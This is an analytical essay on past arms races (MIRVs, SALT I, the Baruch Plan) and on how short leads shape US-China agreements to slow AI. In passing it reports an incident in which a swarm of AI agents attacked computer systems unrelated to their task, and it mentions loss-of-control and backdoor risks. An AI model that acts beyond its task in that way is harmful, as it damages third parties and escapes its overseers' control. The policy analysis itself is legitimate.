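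Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, which is a reason to doubt that this was movement towards a deal. In the Wilson Center's reading, he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative served this purpose whether or not an agreement was possible. Molotov publicly called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his. Gromyko was relying on old memories, but the date of the crash programme supports his account.

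### Missiles with several warheads

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. President Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965. MIRVs added warheads cheaply without adding missiles, and they could overwhelm the defensive system the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

MIRVs also reduced the number of missiles needed for a first strike. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one missile in its underground silo. To destroy the 1,054 American land-based missiles, the Soviet Union would have needed 2,108 missiles with one warhead each, more than it had. With eight warheads on each missile, it would have needed 264. MIRVs therefore gave both sides more reason to fire first in a crisis, since a missile left in its silo might be destroyed along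 with all its warheads.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American records to reconstruct why the United States did not ban MIRVs. The United States first tested them on 16 August 1968. When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, a ban on further tests was still practical, because satellites and radar could detect test flights. A ban on deployment would have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, because nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a finished missile held. The chance of a simple agreement would therefore disappear once either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. By June 1969 the United States had conducted seven test flights of land-based missiles with MIRVs and scheduled 21 more over the next year.

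Gerard Smith, the government's chief arms control negotiator, proposed that both countries stop where they were. His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could otherwise put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978, for a total of 3,200 on 400 missiles. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, refused. They missed the nuclear superiority the United States had in the early 1960s and hoped that MIRVs would restore some of it. Kissinger also made the more immediate argument that the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year while the United States, short of money and fighting in Vietnam, was adding none.

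Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected Moscow to reject. The two countries' proposals would have allowed different things.

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | banned | allowed | banned | yes |
| Soviet | allowed | allowed only for testing | banned | no |

<br>

The American version of the MIRV ban would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviet Union could not test one at all. The Soviet version would have kept American MIRVs out of service while Soviet engineers caught up. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled Kissinger joking that it was smart of Moscow to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes this recollection and adds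 that Washington's other conditions included dismantling Soviet early-warning radars. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a fairer offer, because Nixon never allowed Gerard Smith to make one.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years from May 1972 but did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The White House defended these terms by citing its estimate that the United States had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. Kissinger told senators that this lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

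The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kissinger had already changed his mind about the value of the American lead. In March 1973 he told a colleague that having as many MIRVs as the Soviet Union would be no help, because it "just makes it a first strike world again". Two months later he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Kissinger privately called this position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev refused the request.

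In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford provisionally agreed on equal limits of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. These limits were high enough for both sides to keep building. On 3 December Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the decisions were made in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. But he had warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles, so he cannot have regretted only that he failed to foresee the problem.

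In 1972 the same negotiations produced a lasting agreement that limited each country to two missile defence sites. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow and the United States was building one to protect its missiles, so neither gave up a large advantage. The two governments could evidently agree on equal limits while competing hard over MIRVs.

### Why leaders held on to leads they could not use

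None of the three leads brought lasting dominance over the main rival, which supports the view that turning a lead into dominance takes a long time. The leading governments were also reluctant to trade their leads for an agreement while they still had something to offer. Britain would do so only if it stayed clearly ahead, and the United States only if it disarmed last. In 1970 the White House preferred no deal on MIRVs.

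Overconfidence explains part of this. The CIA expected the atomic monopoly to last years longer than it did, and Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger underestimated the speed of the Soviet MIRV programme. Timing mattered too. Nixon got his extra warheads at once and left office before the Soviet Union had deployed many of its own. Domestic politics can also make a lead valuable to a government that has no military use for it. Bönker describes how parties, newspapers and shipbuilders in Britain and Germany turned the fleet into a test of national strength, which made its size almost impossible to negotiate.

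In terms of Grieco's formula, these governments behaved as if k were high even when a lead was hard to use. The argument that short leads lower k may therefore describe a state's interests correctly but predict its behaviour poorly.

The followers were just as unwilling to accept a permanent second place. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's proposed sequence for disarmament, and in 1964, when it was far behind, it rejected an American proposal to freeze missile forces. Brezhnev's refusal in 1973 fits this pattern. Soviet leaders became readier to negotiate as they approached parity, and the agreements they signed on missile defence and at the 1974 summit set equal limits for both sides. But Britain still would not agree to parity with Germany in 1912, when Germany had plenty of dreadnoughts, because Britain's empire and food supply depended on control of the sea.

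### How far the comparison with AI goes

These leads lasted three to five years, while leads in AI have usually lasted less than one. The gaps look similar when measured in production cycles, because shipyards and missile factories were also slow. Germany was three years behind when a battleship normally took two years to build, so it trailed by about one and a half cycles. A Chinese lab that is six months behind and releases a major model every six months trails by one cycle. However, a state can start using a new model for hacking within days, whereas Britain needed years to assemble a fleet of dreadnoughts.

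Rivals could also see more of what the other side was doing. They could count hulls, photograph silos and detect the fallout from a Soviet test, and they still made large mistakes. MIRVs are the closest parallel to AI, because satellite images showed the missile but not how many warheads it carried, just as they can now show a data centre but not how capable its models are. But AI companies sell access to many of their best models, so a rival can test those directly, though it learns much less about the ones they keep to themselves.

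The most important difference from AI may be that dreadnoughts, atomic bombs and MIRVs could not help invent their successors. If automated AI research makes a small lead grow, a country that is behind can take little reassurance from the fact that Germany and the Soviet Union caught up. AI also has enormous commercial value, so a government that restrains it gives up income as well as military power, whereas limiting MIRVs did not reduce any country's exports.

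Three cases is also a very small sample, and it isn't random, since all three are famous races in which the rival soon had the weapon too.

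## What short leads mean for the terms of an agreement

Governments that agree to slow AI development still have to decide where each of them stops. Any rule they choose affects the size of the gap between them or how long it lasts, so a state that weighs relative gains will care about the terms as well as the safety they bring.

### Freezes, caps and delays

Suppose both countries advance by one level of capability a month. On the day they sign, the leader is at level 20 and the follower at level 14. The table shows their positions a year later.

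| Terms | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap in levels | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 32 | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Both freeze | 20 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Both go at half speed | 26 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Neither may pass level 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the leader pauses, for three months | 29 | 26 | 3 | 3 |

A freeze keeps the gap at six levels but makes the lead last longer. Without an agreement, the follower would reach level 20 in six months. Under a freeze it can't, so the leader has that level to itself for as long as the freeze holds. If a weapon designed with level-20 AI takes three years to build, a six-month lead is too short to build it, but a three-year freeze is long enough. The follower therefore has good reason to object. The leader may object too if it expects automated research to widen the gap. Going at half speed has a similar but milder effect, because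 the leader has each new capability to itself for 12 months instead of six.

A cap above the leader's current level favours the follower. In the example, the leader reaches level 24 after four months and the follower after ten, and from then on they are equal. The leader gives up its advantage and gets only safety in return. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, complained that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead, and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. A government that shared this view would be unlikely to sign a treaty that let China catch up.

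How much each side gives up depends on how the cap is set and what it counts. Suppose the leader has three times as many chips as the follower. If each country may use only as many as the follower has now, the leader gives up two-thirds of its chips and the follower gives up none. If each gives up half, the ratio stays at three to one. Each side can call the rule it prefers equal treatment. A leader may also accept a limit that looks bad for it if the treaty leaves out something in which it has an advantage, as SALT I left out warheads.

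States that are behind in AI will also ask who wrote the terms. An article from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals and the gap between what technology companies say about safety and what they stand to gain.

### Amodei's waiting period

A delay that binds only the leader uses up its lead. This is the main difficulty with a proposal Dario Amodei made in late 2026.

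In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and wanted to gain that time without giving up the American lead.

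In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation. One is a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests that the wait start at 60 to 90 days and that an agency be free to lengthen it, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

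If a Chinese follower were six months behind and did not wait, a leader that made no progress during a wait would lose a third of its lead in 60 days and half in 90. Three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would bring the countries level.

The real loss should be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days after every model improvement from January 2027. At the median, these waits delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. They would therefore use up about a third of a six-month lead by the first milestone and more than half by the second. With 14-day waits, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

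The effect on the lead also depends on how the follower gets its AI. A lab that relies on distilling the leader's models would also be delayed, though by less. But Amodei's rule restricts only the use of a model for AI development, so a company might still sell the model during the wait. A Chinese lab that gained access through false accounts could then use the model for AI research before the company that built it was allowed to.

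According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A Korean news report, *"美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (정, 2026), lists the measures he has in mind: chip controls, action against distillation and better security at laboratories. He expects them to gain at least one to two years for safety work. He also thinks Beijing might slow down on its own, because AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

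In effect, the leader would offset its own delay by delaying the follower. To a Chinese government concerned with relative gains, the package would look much like a freeze it had never agreed to. The controls might still help negotiations, because a country that expects to run short of chips has more to gain from a deal. But Washington can use them to win concessions only if it is willing to relax them in return, and Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two countries coordinate on safety.

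Lifland thinks safety will need many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. But Amodei said in December that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

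They disagree largely about how much time safety work needs. If it needs three extra months, the United States can use half of a six-month lead for it. If it needs five years, the lead is of little use and only an agreement with China can provide enough time.

### What a cheater gains

Suppose inspectors need three months to detect that one country has broken the agreement, and the other country needs two more to restart its own programme. The cheater then gains up to five months. That is tolerable if turning a lead into lasting power takes two years, but if it takes four months, the cheater can finish a month before the other country restarts.

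The danger also depends on where the two countries stood before.

| Who breaks out | Position before | Position five months later |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, from a freeze | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader 11 months ahead |
| The follower, from a freeze | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader 1 month ahead |
| Either, after a cap has made them equal | Level | Cheater 5 months ahead |

If conversion took eight months, the leader could gain by breaking a freeze, but the follower could not. Neither could gain by breaking a cap. A freeze therefore protects the leader against cheating by the other side much better than it protects the follower, which gives the follower another reason to prefer a cap.

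Secrecy would slow a cheater down. If the cheater worked at half speed until the inspectors caught it and at full speed afterwards, it would gain 3.5 months instead of five. But the inspectors may take longer than average to catch it. If they have a one-in-three chance of noticing each month, they need three months on average, but about 9% of the time they will still have noticed nothing after six. Any time the cheater gains is also worth more when AI is improving faster.

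A country can respond faster by keeping chips, electricity and staff ready, though its rival may take these preparations for a planned breakout. A lead of a few weeks can be enough in hacking, and inspectors are unlikely ever to work that fast. An agreement to limit AI development would need better computer defences alongside it.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that states that understood the dangers of superintelligence would not want to cheat. They call the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

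With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Under Grieco's formula, that threshold is (1 + 2k)/9, which equals one third when k is 1. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when k is above 4.

The result depends on the payoff from racing alone being low. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need a better than even chance that its rival was holding back to justify holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even with a k of zero. Katzke and Futerman justify the low figure with three dangers to the apparent winner. Its rival might attack before the project was finished, it might lose control of the AI, or, even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country.

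The argument depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman take from advocates of a race without defending them. The decisive military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. Both governments must also understand this and put survival first, and each must believe the other does too. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, both the case for racing and this case for a treaty are much weaker.

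A government could choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the choice, and it could do so without perfect verification.

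Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. This December 2024 argument has become harder to defend. Companies now use the same models and chips to serve customers and to automate research. According to Kaplan, Anthropic also trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. Katzke and Futerman conceded that cheaper or more widely distributed training would make control harder.

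### Bargaining when positions may soon change

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly all cooperation between states has two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. Fearon agrees with institutionalists that enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, but he shows that this expectation can also make them bargain harder, since they will have to live with the terms for longer.

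Suppose a deal gives two states benefits worth 10 a year in total, split either 6–4 or 4–6, and ends on a fixed date. A state offered 4 can sign at once or hold out for 6. If the deal would end in nine years, holding out leaves it better off as long as the other side gives in within three. If the deal would end in one year, the other side has to give in within four months. The longer the deal would last, the longer each side can hold out for the better split and still gain from getting it.

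Short leads give states another reason to delay. A follower that expects to catch up within six months can hope for better terms by waiting. The leader should therefore want to sign early, unless it expects automated research to widen its lead. Suppose today's positions would give the leader 60 out of 100 and the follower 40, but the leader expects 70 next year and the follower expects 50. These expectations add up to 120, so they cannot both be right, and no division today gives each side what it expects from waiting. A deal is possible only if both believe a year's delay would destroy more than a sixth of the total, for example through an AI disaster. If they think it would destroy a fifth, the leader expects 56 from waiting and the follower 40, which leaves 4 to bargain over.

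AI may make agreements between states hard both to enforce and to negotiate. If AGI could arrive within two years, states have little time to punish cheating, so enforcement is weak. But if the terms help decide who builds AGI first, their effects could last for decades, and governments will bargain as hard as if the agreement were permanent.

Short agreements with fixed review dates might help, because each side would have less reason to hold out over terms it could soon revise. But either side could also use each review to threaten to leave. Fearon notes that when circumstances change, states often demand new terms and threaten to stop cooperating if they don't get them. In AI, circumstances change every few months. Trump and Xi avoided the problem in September 2026 by agreeing to talk about AI without limiting it.

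### Sharing the gains

A leader that wants a freeze could compensate its rival for agreeing to one, just as State B could win State A's consent with a small transfer. If states can divide the gains freely, they can split them equally, so that neither gains more than the other. Concern about relative gains can therefore never rule out every deal.

Finding something suitable for the leader to hand over is difficult. Chips might help the follower most, but the follower would still have them after the agreement ended. Medicines, or cheap access to AI running in the leader's data centres, are safer to give. But the leader could cut off that access at any time, so the follower would depend on a rival's goodwill. Stafford and Trager found that sharing knowledge often works where payments fail, partly because the leader cannot take it back. For the same reason, sharing knowledge permanently reduces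 the leader's advantage.

Inspections transfer knowledge too. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. The leader in AI probably has more technical secrets to lose than its rivals. Short leads reduce this risk somewhat, since the leader loses little if inspectors learn a method its rivals would have worked out within four months anyway. But short leads do not make it safer to reveal where a data centre is vulnerable to attack.

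### Cooperating only on safety

A more modest agreement would cover only safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of such cooperation. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help one side catch up. It might also expose secrets, or let a partner plant a backdoor in shared software. Safety and capability are hard to separate. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes them both safer and more capable.

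Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate most easily on verification research and shared protocols. A method for confirming how much computing a company used to train a model reveals little about how to build a better model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, contain mostly what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure and joint testing are harder because a rival could use shared computing power to build harmful systems, and testing whether a model could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon involves sensitive information.

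A leading state has given safety technology to a rival before. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The easier areas also have risks. A country that helped design a verification tool could leave in a flaw that would let it cheat, although publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make this harder. Governments and companies also use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted and China then enforced on foreign companies, though they regard such misuse as the exception.

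Sharing safety results can also shorten a lead. If the leader spends two months solving a safety problem and publishes the answer, a follower that would have done the same work saves up to two months. A follower that would have skipped the problem saves no time, but its AI may become safer. The leader can therefore expect to lose the least of its lead by sharing with a rival it thinks is careless.

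Safety cooperation doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which is its main weakness, but it could make limits easier to agree on later. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two governments use their September dialogue to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Neither government would give up much, and better tools could shorten the time it takes to detect a breakout. If detection took one month instead of three, a cheater would gain at most three months instead of five. If the conversion time were four months, the cheater would no longer have time to use its lead.
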